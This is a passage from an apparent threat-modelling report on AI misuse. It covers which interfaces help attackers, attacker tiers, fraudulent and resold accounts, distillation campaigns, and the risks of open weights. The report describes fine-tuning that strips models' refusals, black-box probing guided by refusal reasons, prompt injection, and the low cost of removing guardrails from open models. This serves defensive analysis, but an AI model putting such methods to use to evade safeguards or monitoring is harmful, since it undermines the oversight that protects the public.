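For inversion, the detail of the answer often matters more than the number of queries. Suppose a hospital's model returns a diagnosis with a confidence of 87.3%. An attacker guessing at a patient's data can use changes in that figure to tell whether the guesses are improving. If the model returns only the diagnosis, most changes to the guess won't alter the output. To make inversion harder, the hospital can round or drop the scores, cap queries and look for unusual query patterns. It can also train with differential privacy, which adds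 calibrated noise so that no single record has much influence on the model. Query limits help least when a language model has memorised a passage, because one lucky prompt may be enough to extract it.

Embeddings, another detailed output, are long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Developers use them to search documents. Charnock and colleagues class access to a model's input embeddings as grey-box. Commercial embedding services often run a separate model, in which case they reveal little about the one behind the chat app. The greater danger is that an attacker who steals a database of embeddings may be able to reconstruct parts of the original documents, because an embedding retains much of the content of its text. A company should guard that database as carefully as the documents.

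### Visible reasoning

A reasoning model's written working can help an attacker decide whether to keep trying. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can use it to tell a refusal from a real lack of ability, and an attacker can use it the same way. The working is also better than the answers alone for training a copy of the model, because it shows the steps.

Providers now withhold most of a model's reasoning. Anthropic lets customers read a summary, and one of its classifiers blocks requests to reproduce the full reasoning in the answer. The wording that triggers the classifier can be in the system prompt or a tool's description as well as in the user's message. Google encrypts the reasoning that its API passes back to the customer between calls. According to Anthropic, a block of reasoning from Claude Fable 5.2 works only in the account that produced it or a linked one, so an attacker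 cannot reuse it in an unrelated account.

The restriction also hinders outsiders with good motives. A customer who wants to know why the model made a bad decision gets the same summary as the attacker.

### Tools and code execution

Tools give the attacker little extra knowledge of the model, but they let the model do work the attacker would otherwise have to do. A model that only writes text can draft a fraudulent email. With a browser and an email account, it can also find recipients, send messages and deal with replies. Tools therefore matter most to attackers who lack time or technical skill.

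Providers are expanding this level of access. Tech Dev Notes' *Release notes* (2026), a copy of Google's changelog, records that Google launched a preview of computer use for Gemini 3.5 Flash in June, covering browsers, phones and desktops. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can carry out long tasks across code, browsers and professional software, and divide the work among subordinate agents.

Providers introduced new controls along with the new capabilities. Google's launch included adjustable safety policies and prompt-injection detection. On 30 October OpenAI added an optional automatic review, in which a model approves or denies an agent's requests to use certain tools or permissions. OpenAI also advises customers to audit the files that GPT-6 Astra can read, because the model is more sensitive than earlier ones to instructions in them. Claude Fable 5.2 rejects requests that would force it to call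 a tool, but customers can still offer it tools and ask it to use them.

Many of these controls are optional customer settings. They protect an honest customer whose agent reads a hostile web page, but a customer who is the attacker will leave them off. Against that customer, the provider has to rely on its own measures, such as classifiers and account monitoring. A threat model should list the two kinds of control separately, because a long list of optional settings can make a product look better defended against misuse than it is.

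### Fine-tuning

Unlike the interfaces described so far, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. An attacker might weaken the model's refusals through the same interface that a company might use to make it answer support questions in the house style.

*Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, February 2025), a study by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then offered for fine-tuning. This required only a customer's access to their APIs. The study also tested a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone could download.

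Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost every request in StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful prompts, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%. Afterwards, all four scored above 80% and rarely refused. A language model assigns the score based on whether an answer is specific and convincing, so a high score doesn't show that the instructions would work. One version of R1 scored over 93% but had stopped reasoning and gave much worse answers. The researchers excluded it from their main result and checked by hand that the version they reported usually gave detailed replies.

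The full paper, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), followed in July and added GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with similar results. A fine-tuning job on a closed model cost about $50 on average and took between an hour and a half and four hours. OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock service, which hosted Claude 3 Haiku, screened the training data for harmful material, but this did not stop the attack. Google's Vertex AI did not screen the data. Three of the four OpenAI models checked did about as well on a general knowledge test after fine-tuning as before, so the attacker usually kept the model's abilities.

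Murphy and colleagues argue that anyone releasing a fine-tunable model should assume they are also releasing its "evil twin", with the same abilities and no refusals. The assumption follows almost directly for downloadable models but is too strong for hosted ones, because a simple filter on the models' answers would have blocked the attacks they used, according to their own February post. Fine-tuning can't remove such a filter, since it runs outside the weights, though they warn that more sophisticated attacks might get past it. The assumption is therefore a sensible starting point for a hosted model, and a provider can depart from it if it shows that its filters also cover customers' fine-tuned versions and hold up under attack.

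Since then OpenAI has been phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. It stopped accepting new organisations on 7 May 2026. On 2 July it cut off organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 means 14 January. OpenAI gives no reason for the closure in its timetable, so the timetable is not evidence that the attacks prompted it.

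The software company Tessl (2026) reports that business customers can still fine-tune Gemini through Vertex AI and Claude through Bedrock. FAR.AI's results do not show how the models these services now offer would respond, so a team that depends on one of them should test the model it uses.

### How weak is black-box access?

Black-box access is often treated as relatively harmless, which is fair for learning about a model's internals but much less convincing for getting past guardrails. Extracting one layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would have cost two thousand dollars, and the features that made this possible are now mostly gone.

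An attacker with the weights can calculate which changes to a request bring the model closer to complying. Without the weights, an attacker can try many variations and keep the ones that get further. This works if attempts are easy to make and the responses show which ones came closer. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* describes attacks that need only text and are guided by the model's own comparative judgements. According to the paper, larger and better-calibrated models can be more vulnerable to these attacks. The paper draws its threats from incident databases and published papers, gathered partly with a language model, so it is evidence that such attacks exist but doesn't measure how often they succeed.

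Providers sometimes reveal which defence blocked a user. When a classifier stops a request, Anthropic's API names the policy area responsible, and Anthropic says developers can use this to tell a classifier's block from a refusal by the model. An honest developer's software can then pass the request to a different model or explain the problem to the user. But an attacker also learns which defence stopped them and on what subject, so they don't have to guess what to change.

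Anthropic now charges for some of this probing. According to longform.social, when Claude Fable 5 was new, refusals that arrived before any output were free and did not count against rate limits. They now count against those limits, and Anthropic charges for refusals concerning biology, competing models and extraction of reasoning "to disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale". It chose these categories because they produce few false alarms. Cybersecurity refusals remain free, both for attackers and for legitimate security researchers whom the classifier blocks by mistake.

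At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, a thousand blocked requests of 400 tokens each would cost only $3.20. Rate limits probably slow an attacker more than the price does, and a provider that notices a thousand blocked requests about biology can close the account. Anthropic also requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5.2, so it can examine past requests. But an attacker may spread the attempts over many accounts. Carlini and colleagues raised this problem for their own attack, and noted that tracking queries across all users creates privacy risks.

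"Black-box" is therefore too coarse a label for a threat model. For each position, the team should record how many attempts it allows, how detailed the answers are, and whether a blocked request reveals the reason. A public API that allows many attempts and gives reasons for refusals may help a patient attacker more than a grey-box interface open to a few monitored customers.

| Rung | What it adds | Attacks it makes possible or cheaper | Typical restrictions in late 2026 |
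|---|---|---|---|
| Text in and out | Answers to any question, in bulk through an API | Jailbreaks, approximate copying, recovery of memorised text | Classifiers, rate limits, charges for some blocked requests |
| System prompt and history | Control over the model's instructions and apparent past | Jailbreaks that rely on a false setting | No prefilling on some newer models; checks for edited conversations |
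| Sampling settings | Control over randomness | Faster search for unusual answers; possible leakage of token scores | Settings ignored or rejected on many newer models |
| Token probabilities | Numerical detail behind each word | Extraction of the last layer, inversion, membership inference | Absent from Gemini 3.x and from OpenAI's models when they reason |
| Embeddings | A detailed numerical summary of a text | Reconstruction of stored documents | Separate embedding models; protection of the stored data |
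| Visible reasoning | The steps behind an answer or refusal | Better copies, better-informed jailbreaks | Summaries, encryption, reasoning usable only in the original account |
| Tools and code execution | The ability to act | Automated misuse, harm through prompt injection | Permission reviews, injection detection, safety policies, often optional |
| Fine-tuning | Changes to the weights, without sight of them | Removal of trained refusals | Screening of training data; closure to new customers at OpenAI |

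## Estimating who can get access

An interface for fine-tuning a model is far more worrying if anyone with a bank card can use it than if only a dozen known customers can. Once modellers know what each interface allows, they need to estimate who will get access to it. They list the attackers who might want access and the routes by which they could get it, then estimate the chance that the check on each route stops them. Evidence is scarcest for the checks, because developers publish more about the fraudulent accounts they have caught than about how often their checks fail.

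An attacker needs only one route that works. A strict identity check at sign-up does little against someone who can buy a working account from a reseller. The estimate for each class of attacker should therefore start from their easiest route.

### Actor tiers

An actor tier is a class of attacker defined by skill, money, time and organisation. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer could argue that its guardrails keep the risk of misuse low. Their attacker is a novice with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000. They count an effort as a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

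For more capable attackers, modellers can use the five levels of "operational capacity" (OC) that RAND, an American research organisation, defined in 2024 for a study of the theft of model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends that work to the theft of research secrets and keeps the same levels.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Typical operations |
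|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees |
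| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as legal cover | Many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | The top priorities of the most capable states |

The levels describe operations, so one actor can appear at several. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they mount only a handful at OC5. For a state, the modeller therefore has to judge how highly it would prioritise a particular AI model as a target. Cost estimates can mislead. In RAND's example, an analyst estimates that a way to break into the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state agency may already have one and can use it repeatedly, so its next attack costs much less.

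Clymer and colleagues' novice doesn't fit neatly on this scale, because the novice may have three times the budget of an OC2 hacker and know nothing about hacking. RAND's levels measure the ability to break into an organisation, while Clymer and colleagues are concerned with experience in the field where the harm would occur. Someone can have either ability without the other. A trained virologist, for example, might be unable to steal a password. Recording the two abilities separately is useful because skill at intrusion determines which routes are open to someone, while skill in the field determines what they can do with the model.

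Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked twenty specialists which ways of stealing an AI company's research secrets would be feasible for attackers at each level. The specialists thought several were feasible even at OC1, including exposed credentials, social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and misconfigured systems. These methods need little skill because they rely on the defender's mistakes. The ratings are opinions about research secrets, and nobody has measured how often these methods succeed against customer accounts. They are still a good reason not to assume that only attackers at the higher levels steal credentials. In the 2024 study, RAND found that experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two levels that cover states.

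### Ordinary sign-up and false identities

The easiest way to get access is to open an account. A developer may ask for a phone number or a payment card and refuse customers from some countries, but it wants most people who try to sign up to succeed. For a public chat app, a modeller should assume that every tier of attacker can get access.

Capable attackers also use this route. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in August 2025. A criminal had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to automate reconnaissance and break-ins that may have affected at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same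 product against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. A state-backed group might be able to attack Anthropic's own servers, but it did not need to, because Claude Code is sold to the public.

An ordinary account may also be enough for a terrorist. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, three in five AI models failed a safety test by Tech Against Terrorism, a group that opposes terrorist use of the internet. An attacker can choose among models, so the two in five that passed offer little protection while the others are available. However, a failed test doesn't show that the model's answers would have helped anyone carry out an attack.

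Identity checks, called know-your-customer checks in the financial industry, are meant to stop people whom the developer has banned or would not accept. Clymer and colleagues include them among the guardrails of a hypothetical developer and suggest login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, as one way to do them. Their main purpose is to make a ban a real setback, since someone who can open a new account in five minutes loses almost nothing when the old one closes.

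Clymer and colleagues also propose a way to measure how well this works. One group of testers tries to get past the model's guardrails without being banned, and the developer adds a time penalty whenever it would have banned them. A separate group tries to defeat the identity checks, which shows how long the penalty should be. Experts estimate the effect of methods that testers cannot legally try, such as using stolen documents. The penalty counts toward the evasion cost, which is the time or money an attacker must spend to get past the guardrails. The paper reports no results from this procedure, and developers have published little that could be used to estimate the penalty.

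Repeated attempts weaken identity checks, just as they weaken defences against prompt injection. If a check catches 95% of false identities and a rejected applicant can try again under another name, they have a 64% chance of getting through within 20 attempts. The check is much stronger if the developer can link the attempts, for example through a shared payment card or device. Nationality can be harder to verify than a name, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed.

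### Fraudulent accounts in bulk

The best public figures on account fraud come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Distillation means making an approximate copy of a model from its answers. Companies routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using distillation to copy Claude's abilities in breach of its terms. Together they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

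| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it tried to copy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, avoidance of politically sensitive topics |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

These totals average roughly 670 exchanges per account. A busy customer could make that many honestly, so a per-account limit low enough to prevent the copying would also have restricted legitimate users. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts, which revealed shared payment methods, synchronised timing and tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at the same narrow ability. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

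Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the three companies with "high confidence", based partly on technical data that outsiders cannot examine and, in some cases, on confirmation from industry partners. It also competes with the accused companies and uses the case to argue for export controls on chips. Its account has some support. According to Just Security, an online journal on law and security policy, three leading US developers disclosed such campaigns that month, and OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

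The number of accounts is credible even to someone who doubts the attribution, because Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate how many fraudulent customers it had let in. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but this restriction failed on a large scale against customers willing to use false accounts.

### Resellers and proxy services

The three companies could get access through commercial proxy services instead of opening all those accounts themselves. Anthropic says these services resell access to Claude and other leading models through networks of fraudulent accounts, spread across its own API and other companies' cloud platforms. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests used for copying with those of unrelated customers to make detection harder. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

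When access is resold, an attacker doesn't need the skill to obtain it directly. A novice who could never pass an identity check or manage a hundred accounts can pay someone who does both for a living. The developer sees only the reseller's account, so a ban may affect several customers who did nothing harmful while the attacker moves to another account on the network. A modeller can still roughly estimate the barrier from the price of resold access. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that monitors black markets for jailbreaks a novice could afford, and a developer could monitor account prices in the same way. If access costs $50 a month, for example, attackers in every tier can afford it.

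Anthropic has responded with classifiers that look for signs of distillation, and it shares technical evidence with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. It has also tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters used most. Each route offers special terms to a group that is hard to verify. False claims to be a security researcher are particularly serious where the programme also gives vetted users a version of the model with fewer guardrails, an arrangement known as trusted access.

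Anthropic gives no figures for fraud before and after these changes. Its success in finding the three campaigns is also weak evidence that it can find other kinds of misuse. Distillation requires a huge number of requests, and that volume makes it detectable. Someone who wants fifty answers about a pathogen can get them through one resold account without producing any pattern across accounts. The developer would have to detect that person from the content of the requests.

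### Stolen keys and compromised customers

An attacker with a stolen key doesn't need to invent an identity, because the key belongs to a customer who has already passed the checks. The developer sees an established account with a good payment history. In August 2025 Google's threat intelligence team reported a theft of this kind, which Hurel and colleagues summarise. Attackers stole the access tokens of Drift, an AI chatbot made by Salesloft. Other companies had connected Drift to their customer records in Salesforce, so the attackers could use the tokens to take large volumes of data from those companies. According to Salesloft, the attackers were mainly looking for more credentials, including keys to Amazon's cloud.

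The attackers in that case wanted data, and there is no sign that they wanted to use an AI model, but the method would work just as well for someone who did. A person who takes over a customer's systems gets whatever access the customer has, which may include fine-tuning or relaxed guardrails that no new account would receive.

The usual protections against stolen credentials are multi-factor authentication, keys that expire automatically, permissions limited to what the customer needs, and alerts when an account behaves unusually. Multi-factor authentication protects the login, but software often uses a token that works without a fresh login, so someone who steals the token can bypass it. Expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen key but does not prevent the theft. Alerts depend on the thief behaving differently from the owner, which is less likely if the owner is a security firm whose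 normal requests already look suspicious.

The number of keys matters as much as how well they are protected. Suppose the invented coding company from earlier sections offers a less restricted model to 500 vetted firms, each with 20 people who hold a key. If one key in a thousand leaks each year, the company should expect ten leaks a year, and at least one is almost certain. With five firms and 100 keys, the yearly chance of a leak falls to about 10%, even if the vetting is no better. In the larger programme, a threat model that lists only "vetted customers" as users of the less restricted model would be wrong nearly every year.

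### Employees and outside evaluators

Some people can do harm because the developer deliberately gave them access. RAND puts insiders in OC3 alongside criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment, even though a single employee has far less money and often less skill. Hurel and colleagues mention a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged in 2025 with economic espionage and theft of trade secrets concerning the hardware and software used in Google's data centres for training AI.

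Background checks and monitoring can reduce this risk, but there is little public evidence on how much. RAND places more emphasis on giving fewer people access to the weights and making the weights hard to copy through the tools those people use. These measures work even if the developer has misjudged someone. They do less to stop employees from revealing secrets in conversation, which the specialists in the 2026 study considered a major risk.

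Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities and weak guardrails, pose a harder problem, because good tests often require deep access. Hurel and colleagues held three workshops on the subject in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all. The result is a matrix that rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of security risk. These are its ratings for five of the eight risks:

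| Access given to the evaluator | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Jailbreak | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Configuration, such as system prompts | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
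| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Low | Medium | High | – |
| Tools and connected systems | – | – | Medium | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

"High" means that the attack would be significantly harder without this kind of access. "Medium" means that the access helps but is not the main mechanism, and "low" means that it contributes little. The ratings do not measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. For example, question-and-answer access is rated "high" for jailbreaks because an attacker can hardly attempt one without it, but Hurel and colleagues judge it to be among the least risky kinds of access overall. They consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous.

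They call the ratings indicative, and the matrix has some inconsistencies. It shows no risk of stolen credentials from access to tools and connected systems, but another table in the same paper lists that risk and gives authentication tokens as an example of what the evaluator would hold. Google supported the project, and developers took part in the workshops, so some of the people who decide how much access evaluators get also helped rate the risks of that access.

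A modeller can best use the matrix as a list of questions about each evaluator. For example, if a testing firm will fine-tune the model for six weeks, the "high" under lasting access raises the question of who will cancel the firm's credentials afterwards. Hurel and colleagues recommend automatic expiry, regular reviews of who still has access and a search for dormant accounts. They also suggest letting evaluators work with weights only in an environment from which they cannot export anything, but they do not report tests of these controls. Meta's release of LLaMA in February 2023 shows what can happen without such controls. Meta gave the model to approved researchers without restricting access to the underlying files, and the complete model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

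The matrix doesn't show how many people hold each kind of access. A developer might have six evaluators who can alter the model and tens of millions of users who can only ask it questions. Each evaluator could do more damage, but the developer knows who they are and has contracts with them. Before comparing the two groups, the modeller has to consider the number of people in each alongside the ratings.

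### What threat reports leave out

Developers' reports on misuse are the best evidence that attackers use particular routes, but they are poor evidence of how many attackers do, because they include only the misuse that somebody noticed. Anthropic reported 24,000 fraudulent accounts of this type. The true total would be about 27,000 if it caught 90% of them and 240,000 if it caught 10%, and nothing in the report rules out either figure.

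The missing cases probably differ from the known ones. RAND warned in 2024 that most advanced hacking groups go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A count of known cases would therefore underestimate advanced attackers the most. Developers may also mistake a novice who asks a few careful questions for a student. The cases they report are likely to be those with many requests, reused infrastructure or an obvious victim.

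Developers also choose what to publish. They may get credit for reporting that they caught a foreign intelligence service, but would mostly be embarrassed to report that a thousand fraudsters passed an identity check. And no developer can report misuse of a model that runs on the attacker's own computer.

Threat reports can set a minimum for estimates of attackers' access. After February 2026, nobody modelling a hosted AI system can reasonably assume that attackers will be unable to get thousands of accounts. A modeller who finds no reported cases of attackers using a particular route to access should leave the estimate uncertain instead of lowering it, unless the developer had a good way of detecting that kind of misuse.

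### Predicting the route before an attack

Because past cases are an uneven guide, some researchers work backwards from an attack that hasn't happened. In a pre-mortem, people assume that a plan has failed and ask what the most likely causes were. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Stephen Casper et al., Harvard Belfer Center, October 2026) examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack of this kind may occur.

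This approach implies that attackers may not need to be especially skilled at breaking in. If a developer releases a model with weak guardrails, or a distributor passes it on without checks, an OC1 or OC2 group can use a route that would otherwise require much greater resources. Including distributors also means searching the cloud platforms, resellers and download sites that supply the model, as well as the developer's own sign-up page. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) relays the warning that companies must act now.

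Other recent work on terrorism suggests that ordinary routes are the most likely. Juelich's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) reports that the jihadist group Boko Haram has already integrated AI into its combat and daily operations. Juelich also co-wrote the pre-mortem, so the two sources are not fully independent. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that extremists will exploit AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, with effects that build up gradually. A group that works this way will use whatever is easiest to obtain. It has little reason to steal a closely guarded model unless that model can do something important that the available ones cannot.

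The nine predictions concern a single future event, so it may be years before anyone can score them, and one attack would be a small sample. A company can use the same method to predict more frequent events. The coding company might predict that most serious misuse of its agent over the next year will come through stolen customer keys, and that fewer than one case in ten will involve a false identity at sign-up. It can then check these predictions against the cases it investigates. It will also need reports from customers and outside researchers to find the misuse that its own monitoring misses.

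## When the attacker holds the weights

The developer can cancel access that an attacker has through an account, a key or an evaluator's contract. But an attacker with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own or rented computers, where the developer can't see the requests and has no account to ban.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, repair guardrails as people find weaknesses, control who uses the model or withdraw it. Of the guardrails that GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* surveys, only filtered training data and trained refusals still apply after release, and whoever holds the weights can try to undo both by training the model further.

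Monitoring may also deter people it never catches. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers who used hosted models risked exposing their techniques, goals and targets to defenders, and that this risk limited their use of AI agents. GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released for download in June 2026, removed that risk. Saxe's explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured how many attackers held back for this reason.

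The main remaining barrier is the cost of computing power, which is low. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack on a corporate network cost about $46 to run with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' list prices. Even an OC1 attacker, to whom RAND assigns a budget of $1,000, could pay for about twenty of the $46 runs.

An attacker may have a model's weights because the developer published them or because someone stole them. After an open release, the threat modeller should assume that every actor tier has white-box access. For a closed model, the modeller has to estimate who could steal the weights.

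### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers used to assess an open release mainly by checking how often the model refused harmful requests. That test covers only the published version, which an attacker can retrain. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues instead tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could, a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

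The researchers assume an attacker who has technical expertise, good infrastructure for training models, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who cannot build a model of this quality from scratch. The budget alone would put such an attacker above most of RAND's OC3 operations. The researchers also used OpenAI's own training methods, which few outsiders could match.

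Some of the fine-tuning cut the model's refusal rate for unsafe requests to nearly zero, while the model kept its general abilities. Further training was meant to improve the model in biology, with the help of a web browser, and in cybersecurity, with practice on 264 hacking puzzles.

For comparison, Wallace and colleagues used three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

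In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored below it on the others. It was generally the strongest open model, though often by a small margin. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. In cybersecurity, fine-tuning barely helped. The improvement on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available, and OpenAI considered the results when deciding to publish the weights.

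The comparison with other open models probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not fine-tune the others. But the study may underestimate how dangerous gpt-oss could become, because the training sets were small and the tools simple. Many of the cybersecurity failures came from poor time management and clumsy tool use, which better software around the model might reduce. Anyone who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 can add that software later, so a worst-case estimate goes out of date even though the weights stay the same.

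The person who retrains a model also needn't be the person who causes harm with it. Wallace and colleagues note that people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models. Once one skilled group has retrained a model and shared it, a novice only needs to download it. A threat model should therefore not assume that only the attacker tiers capable of retraining a model can use the retrained version.

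### How far open models trail closed ones

In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues judged every model they had evaluated to be well below the High threshold in cybersecurity. That finding is now out of date. A year later, Z.ai released GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted defenders in April because of its hacking ability. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 had scored zero.

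Anthropic sells closed models and benefits from warnings about open ones, but others have reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.3's abilities. In October, the research organisation Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates, for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

Several groups have estimated how long open models take to catch up with closed ones by finding the earliest closed model that did as well as a given open model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent figures, from 3 December.

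| Source and date | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, for Amazon Ergo, the leading American open model | 177 days |

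AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity through most of 2025, so the lag has shrunk by AISI's own tests. Epoch AI's later figure comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the lag has grown again. The lag grows every day until the next open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

According to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. This difference may matter less to an attacker. In a joint British and American test, Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models managed six or seven (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). An attacker who can make ten attempts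 may be satisfied with one success. Repeated failures are more of a problem on a live network, where they can alert the defenders.

In a threat model of a hosted system, the lag limits how long guardrails can restrict access to a new ability. If recent lags persist, a company that launches a new ability behind strict guardrails in January should expect a downloadable model to match it between April and August. Until then, the guardrails still protect against misuse, and defenders can repair the weaknesses that the ability exposes.

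### Guardrails meant to survive retraining

Trained refusals give little protection once the attacker has the weights. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's refusals at about $1,200, and many attackers would not need to spend that much. Fasano and colleagues got past the model's guardrails between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their guardrails in place.

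The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported more mixed results for the previous model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking and resisted public jailbreaks moderately well. But it never refused in ten tasks that required it to develop an exploit and stated no malicious purpose. CAISI tested the model with its refusals intact and describes the results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse it.

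Filtering the training data is a more promising approach because removing a model's refusals does not supply knowledge the model never learned, such as how to handle a dangerous pathogen. The attacker has to find suitable material and train the model on it, or let the model look it up.

The evidence from gpt-oss on filtering training data is discouraging. OpenAI filtered out hazardous biological material and roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in the same way. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology. They add that an attacker might likewise gain little by training gpt-oss on the missing data.

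This was a mild intervention, so it is weak evidence against more thorough filtering. Wallace and colleagues cite *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, which presents filtering as a way to build tamper-resistant guardrails into open models. Filtering probably suits biology better than cybersecurity, since much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming knowledge. Filtering also does less for a model that can browse the web, because the model can find some of what its developer left out.

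Z.ai tried to reduce the risk by staging the release of GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, and gave selected security partners access first. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after publication. Two weeks is a short head start for defenders, who may need months to install a fix across a large organisation.

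### Theft and RAND's security levels

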